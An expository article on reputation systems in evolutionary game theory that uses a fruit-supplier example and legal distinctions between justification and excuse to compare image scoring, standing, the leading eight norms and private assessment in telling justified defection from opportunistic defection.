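# Reputation systems that distinguish justified from opportunistic defection

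## When defection is legitimate

A reputation system gathers what people know about how someone treated earlier partners, so that later partners can decide whether to deal with that person. Credit files, seller ratings and gossip all do this. They give people a reason to keep commitments even to strangers, because breaking a commitment drives away future partners. But observers usually see what a person did and have to guess why.

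A supplier who has promised a buyer a hundred crates of fruit by Friday might deliver none for any of five reasons. The supplier may have learned that the buyer had cheated several other firms and refused to serve it. The lorry may have broken down, a frost may have left the supplier with no fruit to send, or a court may have forbidden the sale the day before. Or the supplier may have accepted a better price from a second buyer. Someone waiting at the first buyer's gate would see no lorry in all five cases, but few people would think worse of the supplier unless it had taken the better price.

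In game theory, a *defection* is a failure to cooperate when a partner expects cooperation or a norm requires it. A defection is *legitimate* if the defector should not lose a good reputation for it, and *opportunistic* if the defector acted for private gain without a justification or an excuse.

### Two games and the value of a good name

In the *prisoner's dilemma* two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. The *donation game* is simpler. One player, the donor, may pay a cost c to give the other, the recipient, a larger benefit b. A donor who defects pays nothing and the recipient gets nothing. As Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, point out, the donation game is a special type of prisoner's dilemma. The link is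 easiest to see when two players each act as donor to the other. With b = 3 and c = 1, one player's payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players who meet once both defect and get 0 each, when both could have earned 2 by cooperating.

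Reputation changes this calculation when people meet many partners. In *indirect reciprocity*, people sustain cooperation by helping those with a good reputation for helping others. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, model a very large population in which each round pairs a donor with a recipient at random. Everyone shares one opinion of each member, good or bad, and a *social norm* determines which opinion observers form after seeing an action. Suppose that donors help the good and refuse the bad, and that observers consider only the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. The long-run advantage of being good is then exactly b, because a reputation lasts until its holder next acts as donor. Since both roles are equally likely, the holder has on average one turn as recipient before then, in which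 a good player receives b and a bad one receives nothing.

A donor who faces a good recipient weighs an immediate cost of c = 1 against a good reputation worth b = 3. Cooperating is worthwhile if it raises the donor's chance of a good reputation by more than c/b, which here is one third.

Mistakes reduce that margin. An *execution error* happens when a donor intends to cooperate and fails. Glynatsi and colleagues give a lack of resources as an example, so their single error rate covers both accidents, such as a lorry breaking down, and having nothing to give. A *perception error* happens when an observer mistakes cooperation for defection or the reverse. Le and Baek add assessment errors, in which an observer remembers a donor as good who should count as bad, or the reverse. Perception errors can also result from deception. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection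 detectability* (2024) limits perception errors to defections mistaken for cooperation, on the grounds that defectors have a natural incentive to disguise what they did.

For *stern judging*, the norm that calls it good to help the good and refuse the bad, and bad to do the reverse, Glynatsi and colleagues give the exact condition under which cooperation is stable:

b/c > 1 / [(1 − p)(1 − e)(1 − 2m)]

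Here p is the chance that a defection passes for cooperation, e is the chance that an intended cooperation fails, and m is the chance that observers assign the opposite of the mark that the norm prescribes. If e is 10%, m is 5% and p is 0, b must be at least about 1.23 times c to sustain cooperation. If p rises to 60%, b must be at least about 3.09 times c, so a population with b = 3 and c = 1 can no longer sustain cooperation.

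### Justification and excuse

These models allow for failures but include hardly any reasons for defecting. Philosophers and criminal lawyers have done more to sort the reasons, and much of their work starts from a distinction J. L. Austin drew in *A Plea for Excuses* (1961) between two ways to answer an accusation of doing something bad. In a justification, "we accept responsibility but deny that it was bad", arguing that the act was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. In an excuse, we admit that it was bad but deny full responsibility, or any. Someone who dropped a tea-tray to head off a quarrel has a justification, while someone who dropped it because of a wasp has an excuse.

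German criminal law makes the same distinction in two sections. Under section 34, as translated in the University of Nottingham's *Necessity*, a person who commits an act to avert an imminent danger "does not act unlawfully" if the interest protected substantially outweighs the interest harmed. Under section 35, as quoted in the university's *Duress*, a person who commits an unlawful act to escape a danger to life, limb or freedom "acts without guilt".

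The four grounds for legitimate defection fall on either side of this line:

| Why the crates did not come | Ground | Plea |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer had cheated others | Sanction | Justification |
| A court forbade the sale | Override | Justification |
| The lorry broke down | Accident | Excuse |
| There was no fruit | Inability | Excuse |
| Someone else paid more | None | None |

A *sanction* here is a refusal to help a wrongdoer. An *override* is a defection required by something that takes precedence over the commitment: the law, a safety rule, or a stop order from the defector's *principal*. The principal is the person or organisation the defector acts for.

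In *Justifications and Reasons*, the legal philosopher Gardner gives a reason to think that a supplier who loses the fruit to frost still has a duty to deliver it, even though delivery is impossible. He describes a man who cannot swim watching someone drown. It would be pointless for the man to try a rescue, but his horror makes sense only if he still had reason to save the person. By the same reasoning, the supplier has failed in a duty but has an excuse. Gardner holds that duties survive justifications too. A stronger reason defeats a weaker one without cancelling it, so a person who rightly breaks a commitment may still have cause for regret. For example, a supplier who obeys the court does the right thing but still leaves the buyer without fruit.

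Baron observes in *Excuses, Excuses* that justifications and excuses both exculpate, unlike diplomatic immunity, but that theorists have found it hard to agree on how they differ. Austin himself was unsure how to classify provocation, which may mean that the other person made me lose control or that I was entitled to hit back. Sales law often ignores the distinction. The Iowa Code's *Excuse by failure of presupposed conditions* (2026), one state's enactment of the American Uniform Commercial Code, covers two very different cases in a single sentence. A seller does not commit a breach if delivery becomes impracticable after an event that both sides had assumed would not happen, or if the seller complies in good faith with a government order.

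There are two reasons for a reputation system to distinguish justifications from excuses, even if both save the defector's good name. The first is to guide behaviour. *Justification versus Excuse*, a criminal-law text, reports the argument that people should choose justifiable actions over wrongful but excusable ones, and that they need clear labels to do so. A supplier who refused to supply a cheat should refuse again next time, whereas one whose lorry broke down should try to prevent another breakdown. The second reason is to help buyers predict what a supplier will do. If a supplier's lorry breaks down ten times in a year, the next buyer can learn something about the odds of getting fruit on Friday, even if the supplier was blameless each time. A supplier can act in good faith and still be unreliable, so a single mark for good faith and reliability will misstate one of them.

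### Hard cases

There is no sharp line between accidents and carelessness. Austin remarks that few excuses clear anyone completely, and that someone who breaks a dish may have no better defence than clumsiness, which is itself a fault. How much an excuse achieves depends on how much care the situation called for. Inadvertence may excuse treading on a snail, but not treading on a baby. Austin also quotes *Regina v. Finney* (1874), an English case in which Finney, an asylum attendant, told a patient to get out of the bath. A new colleague distracted him with a question, and he then turned on the hot tap by mistake. The patient was still in the bath and died of the scalds. The judge told the jury that this would have been gross negligence if Finney had known the man was there, but that by his own account he thought the man had got out. The jury acquitted Finney.

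The same questions apply to the supplier's lorry. If the supplier serviced it on schedule, the breakdown is an accident. If the supplier skipped two years of servicing to save money, the accident is partly the result of opportunism, because the supplier kept the savings while the buyer bore the risk. A reputation that can only be good or bad cannot record "honest but careless", so observers must judge such a supplier as one or the other.

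Inability raises a similar problem, because people can bring it on themselves. Suppose the supplier sells the whole crop to a higher bidder on Tuesday and truthfully reports on Friday that there is no fruit. The act to judge is the sale on Tuesday. Similarly, under Section 35 of the German code, the excuse may fail if the offender caused the danger. The United Nations convention on international sales goes further and requires the party who failed to perform to prove that the cause was an impediment beyond their control which they could not reasonably have foreseen, avoided or overcome.

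Tribunals have applied the convention strictly. In its digest of case law, UNCITRAL (2016), the UN's trade law commission, counts five cases in which a seller won an exemption and at least 27 in which a seller's claim failed. A tripling of the market price did not excuse one seller. Another could not deliver because its own supplier demanded cash in advance, but the tribunal held that a seller must guarantee its financial ability to perform. An export ban did not excuse a seller who could have foreseen it when signing. Only disputed cases reach a tribunal, so these counts don't show how often sellers in general have a good excuse, but they do show how much a seller has to prove there. Losing some capacity excuses a seller only in part. Under the Iowa Code, the seller must divide what remains among customers in a fair and reasonable way.

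The hardest case is a defector who had a valid reason to defect but acted for a different one. Suppose the supplier diverts the crates to a better-paying customer on Thursday evening, unaware that a court had forbidden the original sale that afternoon. Ferzan's *Justification and Excuse* (2011) distinguishes objective, subjective and dual views of justification. On an objective view, the court order justifies the defection even though the supplier did not know about it. Gardner defends a dual view, which requires that the person had a valid reason and acted on it. His legal example is *R v Dadson* (1850), in which the court refused to treat a shooting as justified because the man who fired did not know that his target had committed a felony.

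Gardner does not require noble motives, so a supplier who obeys the court indifferently is as justified as one who obeys out of respect for the law. He explains why greed does not justify defection with an account of duties borrowed from Joseph Raz, in which a duty is a reason to do something combined with a reason to disregard certain considerations against it. The supplier's promise to deliver rules out a better price as a ground for backing out, but not a court order. Opportunistic defection is perhaps most clearly defined as defecting for a reason that the commitment had already excluded.

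There is an additional argument for the dual view in reputation systems. The buyer has no complaint about this delivery, since the sale was unlawful. But a supplier who would have diverted the crates even without the order will probably do it again when there is no order, which the next buyer would want to know.

The reverse case is a supplier who obeys an order in good faith, but the order turns out to be void. Under Gardner's test, the supplier would have no justification, because the motive was good but the order gave no valid reason to defect. Yet the supplier hardly deserves a bad reputation. The Iowa Code protects such a seller by counting good-faith compliance with an order "whether or not it later proves to be invalid". German law takes a similar approach to mistakes about an excuse, and holds a person liable only if the mistake was avoidable.

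### Two kinds of mistaken judgment

Observers judging a missed delivery can err by lowering the defector's reputation when the defection was legitimate (a *false condemnation*) or by leaving it intact when the defection was opportunistic (a *false acquittal*).

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an innocent player loses 3 in the long run from each false condemnation. False condemnations also weaken the incentive to try, since effort no longer protects a person from a bad reputation. False acquittals weaken that incentive too. In *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025), cooperation that relies on refusing help to players with bad reputations is stable only if the probability that observers correctly identify a defection, multiplied by b, exceeds c. With b = 3 and c = 1, they must identify more than a third of defections. The model concerns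 defections that observers fail to see, but an invented excuse that everyone believes also leaves the defector with a good reputation. The same threshold should therefore apply to invented excuses, which means observers must acquit fewer than two thirds of opportunistic defectors.

Reducing false condemnations tends to increase false acquittals, and vice versa. Suppose a hundred deliveries are missed, eighty for legitimate reasons and twenty out of opportunism, and the observer knows only that the crates did not come. If the observer condemns every supplier, eighty are falsely condemned and none are falsely acquitted. If the observer pardons every supplier, twenty are falsely acquitted and none are falsely condemned. Tossing a coin produces, on average, forty false condemnations and ten false acquittals. Because the observer cannot treat the two groups differently, the share of legitimate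 defectors condemned and the share of opportunists acquitted always add up to one. Given the ceiling of two thirds, an observer who sees only the act must therefore condemn more than a third of legitimate defectors, or cooperation collapses. Under a lenient observer, the number of opportunists would also rise above twenty, because leniency rewards opportunism.

An observer can reduce false condemnations and false acquittals at the same time only with more information. Suppose 80 of 100 defections are legitimate, and the observer looks for a sign that accompanies 90% of legitimate defections and 10% of opportunistic ones. If the observer condemns everyone who lacks the sign, there will be eight false condemnations and two false acquittals.

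The recipient's reputation is one sign of whether a defection is justified. Glynatsi and colleagues note that norms that take it into account can distinguish justified from unjustified defection, while norms that consider only the action cannot. This is the idea behind *standing*, a status that a person loses by defecting against someone good but not against someone bad. Standing can identify defection used as a sanction, but not defection forced by circumstances such as a broken lorry.

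Knowing the defector's intention would let observers tell accidents from choices and identify the supplier who diverted the crates before hearing of the court order. Observers can rarely see intentions, so they have to infer them from conduct, such as whether the supplier called the buyer as soon as the trouble started. Both the Iowa Code and the sales convention in UNCITRAL's digest require a seller who cannot perform to notify the buyer. Notice also gives the buyer time to find fruit elsewhere.

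A payment that the defector makes afterwards can also help distinguish justified from opportunistic defection, if an opportunist would not find it worth making. With the payoffs above, a payment of 2 exceeds the 1 that an opportunist saved by defecting, but an unlucky supplier would still make it to keep a good reputation worth 3.

Finally, observers may be able to verify the circumstance itself, by looking up the court order or asking the garage about the lorry. This makes overrides, accidents and inability much easier to confirm, but it doesn't show motive. The supplier who sold to the higher bidder and learned of the court order a day later can still produce a genuine order.

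## Refusing to help a defector: image scoring and standing

Game theorists have studied sanctions far more than any of the other three grounds for legitimate defection. Observers can confirm a sanction from the recipient's bad record, which the reputation system already holds, but they need outside evidence to confirm an accident or a court order. Yet in image scoring, the best-known early model, observers ignore the recipient's record when they judge a donor, and much of the later theory deals with the consequences.

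### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave each player a score that starts at 0, rises by one with every act of help and falls by one with every refusal. Each donor has a threshold k and helps anyone whose score is at least k. Players with a very low threshold help everyone, those with a very high one help nobody, and those in between, called *discriminators*, help only recipients with a good enough record. Under this scoring norm, called *image scoring*, helping raises the donor's score and refusing lowers it, regardless of the recipient's record.

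In one simulation, 100 players went through 125 random pairings per generation and then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, with b = 1 and c = 0.1. Players hardly ever met the same partner twice. Starting from a random mix of thresholds, the population converged within 166 generations on k = 0, the strictest threshold at which newcomers still receive help. Nowak and Sigmund also showed that discriminators can hold out against defectors only if q > c/b, where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. With b = 3 and c = 1, donors must know the scores of more than a third of the people they meet. If the number of onlookers stays the same, donors in a larger population are less likely to know a recipient's score. When about ten onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies averaged 90% of a population of 20 but only 18% of a population of 100.

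Cooperation also did not last as long when one offspring in a thousand, on average, adopted a random strategy instead of its parent's. While everyone has a good score, discriminators and unconditional helpers behave alike and earn the same, so unconditional helpers can spread by chance. Once they are common, defectors can exploit them, until discriminators displace the defectors and the cycle starts again. When Nowak and Sigmund left unconditional helpers out of the simulation, cooperation lasted much longer.

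### How one accident spreads

Under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses to help a low scorer loses a point, a further weakness that Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged. In a simpler version with only two marks, everyone starts out good, a player is good after helping and bad after refusing, and donors help only the good. The last column of the table shows the same events under standing, where refusing to help a bad player doesn't harm the refuser's reputation.

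| Turn | Event | Image scoring | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana sets out to help Ben, but her lorry breaks down | Ana becomes bad | Ana becomes bad |
| 2 | Carl meets Ana and refuses her | Carl becomes bad | Carl stays good |
| 3 | Dora meets Carl | Dora refuses and becomes bad | Dora helps and stays good |
| 4 | Eli meets Dora | Eli refuses and becomes bad | Eli helps and stays good |

After four turns of image scoring, four players have bad reputations because of one broken lorry. Each can recover by helping a good player the next time they are a donor. But a bad player is just as likely to be a recipient first, and then whoever refuses to help them becomes bad too. On average, each bad reputation therefore produces one more before it disappears. A single chain may die out by chance, but the number of bad reputations does not tend to shrink, and every new accident adds to it.

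Suppose that one in ten attempts to help fails, that observers make no mistakes, and that each player acts as donor once a round. The share of good players falls by a tenth every round. It drops below half after seven rounds and below 10% after 22, although nobody has tried to cheat.

Leimar and Hammerstein objected in 2001 that discriminators also have no selfish reason to discriminate. Under image scoring, helping lowers the donor's payoff by c and earns a good mark whether the recipient is good or bad. A self-interested donor should therefore help everyone if a good mark is worth more than c, and nobody if it is worth less.

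Unconditional helpers therefore gain on discriminators, but only up to a point. They help the bad as well as the good, so the more of them there are, the less a good mark is worth. In *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, Sigmund (2015) describes how, when some intended help fails, discriminators and unconditional helpers can coexist for a while in a highly cooperative population, but random shocks eventually push it into universal defection. With b = 3, c = 1 and one failure in ten, discriminators would make up about 37% of the mixture in a long game. At that share, the benefit of a good mark exactly equals the payoff given up to earn it, so defectors do no worse than anyone else and only chance keeps them rare.

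### Standing

The economist Robert Sugden proposed a remedy in 1986, twelve years before image scoring. In his game, as Nowak and Sigmund describe it, one randomly chosen player needs help in each round and every other player can contribute. Players are born in good standing and lose it only by refusing to help a needy player who is also in good standing. Sugden saw this as a workable form of mutual insurance, in which people who have contributed can expect support.

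Under standing, Carl's refusal of Ana leaves him good, so Dora has no reason to refuse him and the chain of refusals ends. Accidents still produce bad marks, but those marks no longer lead to others. Suppose, as before, that one intended act of help in ten fails, and that observers count a donor as bad only after a refusal to help someone good. The share of good players now settles at 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%.

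Standing also gives donors a reason to discriminate. Helping a recipient in good standing preserves the donor's own standing. Helping one in bad standing lowers the donor's payoff by c and does no more for the donor's standing than refusing would. Unconditional helpers therefore lose c in encounters where discriminators can refuse without penalty.

Leimar and Hammerstein found that standing usually beat image scoring in their simulations. In *A tale of two defectors* (2003), Panchanathan and Boyd showed that indirect reciprocity cannot rest on image scoring once players make errors, whereas standing is evolutionarily stable, meaning that if everyone follows it, a few players who behave differently will earn less and fail to spread. They explain that image scorers need to know only what others did, while followers of standing also need to know something about intent. They add that indirect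 reciprocity of any kind is highly sensitive to how much information people have.

### The leading eight

Standing is one norm among many, and it doesn't settle whether someone who helps a known cheat should gain or lose by it, or whether a player in bad standing can recover by refusing to help another. Ohtsuki and Iwasa answered such questions by examining every norm of a certain kind.

In their model, an observer who judges a donor can consider the donor's current reputation, the recipient's reputation, and whether the donor helped. Each has two possible values, so a norm must assign a mark in eight situations, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible norms. Players also need an *action rule*, which determines when they help. It covers four situations, one for each combination of the donor's and the recipient's reputation, so there are 2⁴ = 16 action rules. There are therefore 256 × 16 = 4,096 ways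 to pair a norm with an action rule, though Sigmund remarks that most of them are nonsensical.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006) report in *The leading eight* that only eight norms can keep cooperation both high and evolutionarily stable when intended help sometimes fails and the public sometimes hears a false report. Each norm is paired with its own action rule. According to *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023), populations that follow any of these norms approach full cooperation as errors become rare. The table shows the donor's new reputation in each situation.

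| Donor | Recipient | If the donor helps | If the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | *Free* | Good |
| Bad | Bad | *Free* | *Free* |

All eight norms share five entries. Helping a good recipient earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation, whether the donor was good or bad. A good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient stays good. The other three entries can take either value, which gives 2³ = 8 norms.

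Ohtsuki and Iwasa summarize the shared entries as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. Good players keep helping each other. They identify defectors and refuse to help them, and observers accept the refusal as justified. A player with a bad reputation can make amends by helping a good player, after which others help that player again. Image scoring has four of the five shared entries, but it doesn't treat punishment as justified, and that difference alone is enough to keep it from sustaining cooperation.

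The three free entries matter less because they describe rare events. In a mostly good population, two bad players seldom meet, and good donors who follow the action rule don't help bad recipients.

Two of the eight norms ignore the donor's own past, so observers need only second-order information, the recipient's reputation. Both count every refusal to help a bad recipient as good, even when the donor is bad, which Sigmund finds rather odd. A player who has cheated can therefore regain a good reputation by refusing to help another cheat, without giving anything up. A donor who helps a bad recipient earns a good reputation under the mild norm, often called simple standing, but a bad one under stern judging.

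Stern judging is therefore harder on unconditional helpers, who lose both c and their good reputation whenever they help a defector, even though they acted generously. Sigmund reports a slight advantage for stern judging in a population split equally between followers of the two norms, with some unconditional players added. Without unconditional players, neither norm has an advantage. This comparison assumes that everyone knows about every interaction, and stern judging does far worse when people form private opinions from what they happen to see.

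Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested only whether players who *act* differently could invade a population that shares one norm. Sigmund points out that this doesn't show that the norm would survive if some players began to *judge* differently. Each of the leading eight norms can sustain cooperation once a community has adopted it, but the result doesn't explain how a community would come to adopt one.

### Stable cooperation without standing

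Nowak and Sigmund thought that standing came close to how indirect reciprocity works in human communities, but they also saw a case for the simpler rule, image scoring, because it requires discriminators to know less. An observer who uses standing but doesn't know the recipient's record cannot tell a sanction from an ordinary defection, and a wrong mark can then spread to other players.

Brandt and Sigmund (2004), in *The Logic of Reprobation*, compared image scoring with standing and concluded that the importance of distinguishing justified from unjustified defection can depend on details of the model. One such detail, which they studied in extensive simulations of individual players, is how the number of interactions varies between players. Sigmund also cites several models in which people learn more about each other's reputations over time. In these models, under suitable assumptions,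 the mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers becomes properly stable and can repel small groups of defectors.

A second line of work keeps image scoring's indifference to the recipient but makes it more forgiving. Berger (2011), in *Learning to cooperate via indirect reciprocity*, showed that a norm called tolerant scoring can lead a society to stable cooperation. Observers look only at what a player did, as in image scoring, but overlook a single defection. They can do this by sampling two of the player's past actions. Suppose that donors refuse only recipients who refused both times, and that one intended act of help in ten fails. If x is the share of actions that are acts of help, x must satisfy

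x = 0.9 × [1 − (1 − x)²]

which gives x ≈ 0.89. Under plain image scoring, with the same accident rate and no unconditional helpers, it would fall to zero. Berger and Grüne (2016), in *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information*, extend the argument to scores with more than two values. Small errors destabilise cooperation when a score can only be good or bad, but not necessarily when the scale is finer, because one refusal then lowers a good record only slightly.

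These results refute the claim that cooperation can be stable only if observers know whom a donor refused. They are less useful for designing a fair reputation system, because tolerant scoring protects a player who cheats once just as well as one who turns away a single cheat. Someone who refuses half the time for private gain shows two refusals in only a quarter of samples, while someone who rightly turns away two cheats in a row may look like a defector. Tolerance reduces false condemnations but increases false acquittals, whereas standing uses extra information to distinguish justified refusals from cheating.

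Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026), in *A model of local and global reciprocity*, rescue image scoring in a different way. Their players belong to small neighbourhoods. With probability λ, a player meets a neighbour and has seen how that neighbour recently behaved within the neighbourhood. Otherwise the player meets a stranger and knows only the stranger's public reputation. Players use *tit-for-tat* with neighbours, helping any neighbour who helped in that neighbour's last local game, and decide whether to help strangers by their reputations. Observers use image scoring, and behaviour in both settings affects a player's public reputation.

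Frequent local play keeps unconditional helpers from spreading, because they help more often than their neighbours and so earn less. An unconditional defector soon ends all cooperation in its neighbourhood, and from then on it earns no less there than its neighbours. It earns less than they do only when playing strangers, so defectors fail only if local play is not too frequent. For a wide range of benefits and error rates, there is an intermediate λ at which neither can invade.

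In neighbourhoods of two, such a range exists whenever

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2α)(1 − ε)]

where α is the chance that observers assign the wrong mark and ε is the chance that intended help fails. With both at 10%, b must be at least about 1.39 times c. This is the same threshold that Glynatsi and colleagues found for stern judging when no defection passes for cooperation, so in this setting image scoring needs no greater benefit than a norm that recognises sanctions. The result has limits, however. In larger neighbourhoods the range of suitable λ shrinks and can vanish, and the analysis covers invasion by players who always help or always refuse, not by every possible strategy.

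In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, tit-for-tat players who stop helping a neighbouring defector acquire bad public reputations, and strangers then refuse to help them. Cooperation survives in the population as a whole, but the defector's neighbours are worse off. Kawakatsu and colleagues find that forgiveness raises cooperation, which is highest when players help any neighbour who either has behaved well locally or has a good public reputation. A player who has wrongly lost a good public reputation can then still get help from people with first-hand knowledge of their behaviour. But in neighbourhoods of two with frequent errors, the most forgiving strategies no longer keep out both kinds of invader.

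### When one member of a group is bad

When three firms agree to share the cost of a road and one is a known cheat, an honest firm must decide whether it should still pay. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, study this problem in groups of more than two with a *public goods game*. Each member of a group either contributes one unit to a common pool or keeps it. The pool is multiplied by a factor R, which is greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players, and everyone receives an equal share, including those who contributed nothing.

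With three players, observers have to consider whether both, one or neither of a player's two partners are good. A norm then has 12 entries and an action rule has six, which makes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. Wei and colleagues searched all of them for combinations in which cooperation is evolutionarily stable. They found 656 with R = 2 and every error rate at 2%. Lowering R reduces the return on contributing, and the number fell to 250 at R = 1.5 and 128 at R = 1.1.

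Those 128 norms also maintain the most cooperation, with payoffs above 90% of the maximum. Their common principle is "all good, help; one bad, halt". Anyone whose partners are both good earns a good reputation by contributing and a bad one otherwise. A good player with exactly one bad partner should not contribute, and stays good by not doing so. These requirements fix five of the norm's 12 entries. The other seven can take either value, which gives 2⁷ = 128 norms, each with one suitable action rule. The same principle holds in groups of four, where it leaves 11 entries free and allows 2,048 norms. With only two players, it reduces to the leading eight.

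To keep defection from spreading, good players need to stop contributing even when only one of their partners is bad. Defectors start out rare, so a new defector will almost always be in a group with two good players. If those players contribute, the defector profits and its strategy spreads. Groups with two bad members hardly ever form in a successful population, so it makes little difference how observers judge behaviour in them.

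Withholding from a group is a less precise sanction than refusing an individual because it also harms good members. In a three-player group with one defector, each unit that a good player withholds reduces every member's return by R/3. With R = 2, the other good member loses two thirds of a unit for having been grouped with a defector. A player who does not withhold may lose standing, depending on how the free entries are set, so keeping a good name can require this harm.

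Wei and colleagues calculate that, for the 128 norms, each percentage point of accidental failures lowers the payoff by about 3% of its maximum, and each point of wrongly assigned bad marks lowers it by about 2%. Wrongly assigned good marks have almost no direct effect on the payoff, although they make it somewhat easier for defectors to invade. So when most people are trying to cooperate, wrongly assigned bad marks do more immediate damage than wrongly assigned good ones.

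False condemnations can also destroy cooperation. In the two-player models, a population that uses a given norm and action rule ends up with the same share of good players wherever it starts. But 12 of the 128 group norms have a *tipping point*. If the share of good players starts above it, the population recovers from errors and cooperation prevails; otherwise, almost everyone ends up bad and stops contributing.

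These 12 norms can have tipping points because they make it hard to regain a good name. Under some of them, a bad player can recover only in a group whose other members are all or mostly good, and such groups become scarce as reputations fall. The tipping points appear only if observers wrongly assign bad marks much more often than good ones. In one set of calculations, there were none when mistaken bad marks were no more than about 20 times as frequent as mistaken good ones. Norms that let bad players recover even when good partners are scarce avoid this problem.

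### One ground of justification

The supplier who turned away a buyer with a history of cheating keeps a good reputation under any of the leading eight. The other four suppliers in the fruit example all failed a good buyer, so the model rates them all "bad", whether the cause was a court order, a frost, a broken lorry or a better price.

Even for sanctions, the recipient's record does not reliably show whether refusal is deserved. Ana was bad only because her lorry broke down, yet Carl's refusal counted as justified. If one in ten attempts to help fails and observers make no errors, about 9% of players are bad at any time under the mild norm or stern judging, and all of them are blameless if everyone follows the action rule. Standing also disregards motive. A good player who refuses a bad recipient purely out of self-interest stays as good as one who refuses to uphold the norm. If players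 could choose their recipients, an opportunist could keep a good name indefinitely by seeking out bad players and refusing to help them.

The leading eight condemn accidents but make up for it by letting Ana regain her good name as soon as she helps someone good. This works for a fault that strikes at random and is gone by the next turn, but not for a supplier who has no fruit all season or is under a lasting court order, because every good buyer the supplier turns away brings another bad mark.

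## When observers disagree about who deserved a refusal

Under the leading eight, someone who refuses to help a cheat keeps a good reputation, provided observers agree on who the cheats are. Ohtsuki and Iwasa guaranteed this agreement by giving everyone the same opinion of each player, an assumption Glynatsi and colleagues also make and describe as a strong idealization. Under *private assessment*, each observer keeps a separate opinion of every player. Two observers can then disagree because they saw different acts or because one made a mistake.

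Suppose Ana once saw Carl let a partner down and thinks he is bad, while Ben saw Carl help someone and thinks he is good. When Ana refuses to help Carl, she believes she is punishing a cheat. Ben sees her refuse someone he thinks is good, so he marks her as bad. People who punish wrongdoers therefore lose reputation when observers don't recognise the refusal as a punishment. *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* (Okada, 2020) calls this the *dilemma of punishment*.

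If Carl is a cheat, Ben has wrongly condemned Ana. If Carl is good, Ana resembles the supplier who obeyed a void court order in good faith, since she had no valid reason to refuse but wasn't acting for gain. Ben cannot tell from his opinion of Carl which of these is true, or whether Ana simply refused out of self-interest.

### How one disagreement becomes many

Observers' disagreement about Ana can spread to the people who later deal with her. The table shows what happens under stern judging and under simple standing, the mild norm that approves of anything a donor does to a bad recipient. Both cases assume that nobody makes any further mistakes.

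| Event | Ana's view of the donor | Ben's view under stern judging | Ben's view under simple standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana refuses Carl | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Dora helps Ana | Good | Bad | Good |
| Eli helps Dora | Good | Bad | Good |

Under simple standing, Dora's help ends the disagreement, because everyone gives a good mark for helping. Under stern judging, Ben thinks Dora has helped a bad player and marks her down. If she had refused Ana, Ben would have approved, but Ana would not. Uchida and Sasaki (2013) identify this as the norm's basic weakness in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*. Two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, whatever the donor does.

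Only a second error can bring them back together, and errors more often drive observers apart while most of them agree. Suppose everyone starts out good, each player acts as donor once a round in front of the whole population, and observers independently assign the wrong mark 5% of the time. Exactly one of two observers then errs in 9.5% of cases. If D is the share of players about whom two observers disagree, the share in the next round is

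D′ = 0.095 × (1 − D) + 0.905 × D

Disagreement between the two observers (D) reaches 9.5% after one round, 23% after three and 44% after ten. It levels off at 50%, the rate expected if both judged at random. A lower error rate slows the rise, but D still levels off at 50%.

Every player therefore ends up with a good mark from half the population, so defectors look as good as anyone else. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) notes that this holds whatever mix of strategies the players use. With b = 3, c = 1 and no execution errors, a defector who takes one turn in each role earns 1.5 on average. A player who helps only the good earns 1, because they receive the same help but lose c when they help, which is half the time.

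Disagreement among observers lowers the share of good opinions less under simple standing than under stern judging. The same paper gives formulas for a population of discriminators in which each observer judges a donor from a different act. If 2% of intended help fails and observers assign 2% of marks wrongly, 83% of opinions are good under simple standing, compared with 50% under stern judging and 34% under image scoring. If everyone shared one opinion, the figure would be 96% under either simple standing or stern judging.

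### The leading eight under private assessment

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues simulated all eight norms in a population where observers keep their own marks, miss some acts and misread others (*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, 2018). Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, repeated the test as a baseline with b = 5 and c = 1 (*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, 2023). Each observer sees 90% of acts and mistakes help for refusal, or the reverse, 5% of the time.

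The first test mixed followers of one norm with equal numbers of unconditional helpers and defectors. Followers thought well of each other more than 80% of the time under only two of the eight norms. They had particular trouble recognising defectors under four others, including simple standing and stern judging. Under one norm, everyone eventually looked bad to everyone.

Schmid and colleagues then let strategies spread in a population of 50, where players tended to copy those who earned more and occasionally switched strategies at random. One norm took hold, and on average 89% of the population followed it. Under this norm, good donors lose reputation if they help a bad player. Bad donors can recover by helping anyone, but they get no credit for refusing another bad player. Simple standing and stern judging both lost to defectors.

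*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) tests mathematically whether a few followers of one norm could invade a population that uses another. It covers the 16 norms that consider only the donor's act and the recipient's reputation. Unlike Ohtsuki and Iwasa's original test, it includes players who judge differently. Only three of the norms can be stable, and stern judging is not among them. One is simple standing. Another is *shunning*, which lowers the reputation of anyone who deals with a bad player and is stable only in a narrow range of conditions. Under the third, players judge everyone bad, so nobody helps anyone.

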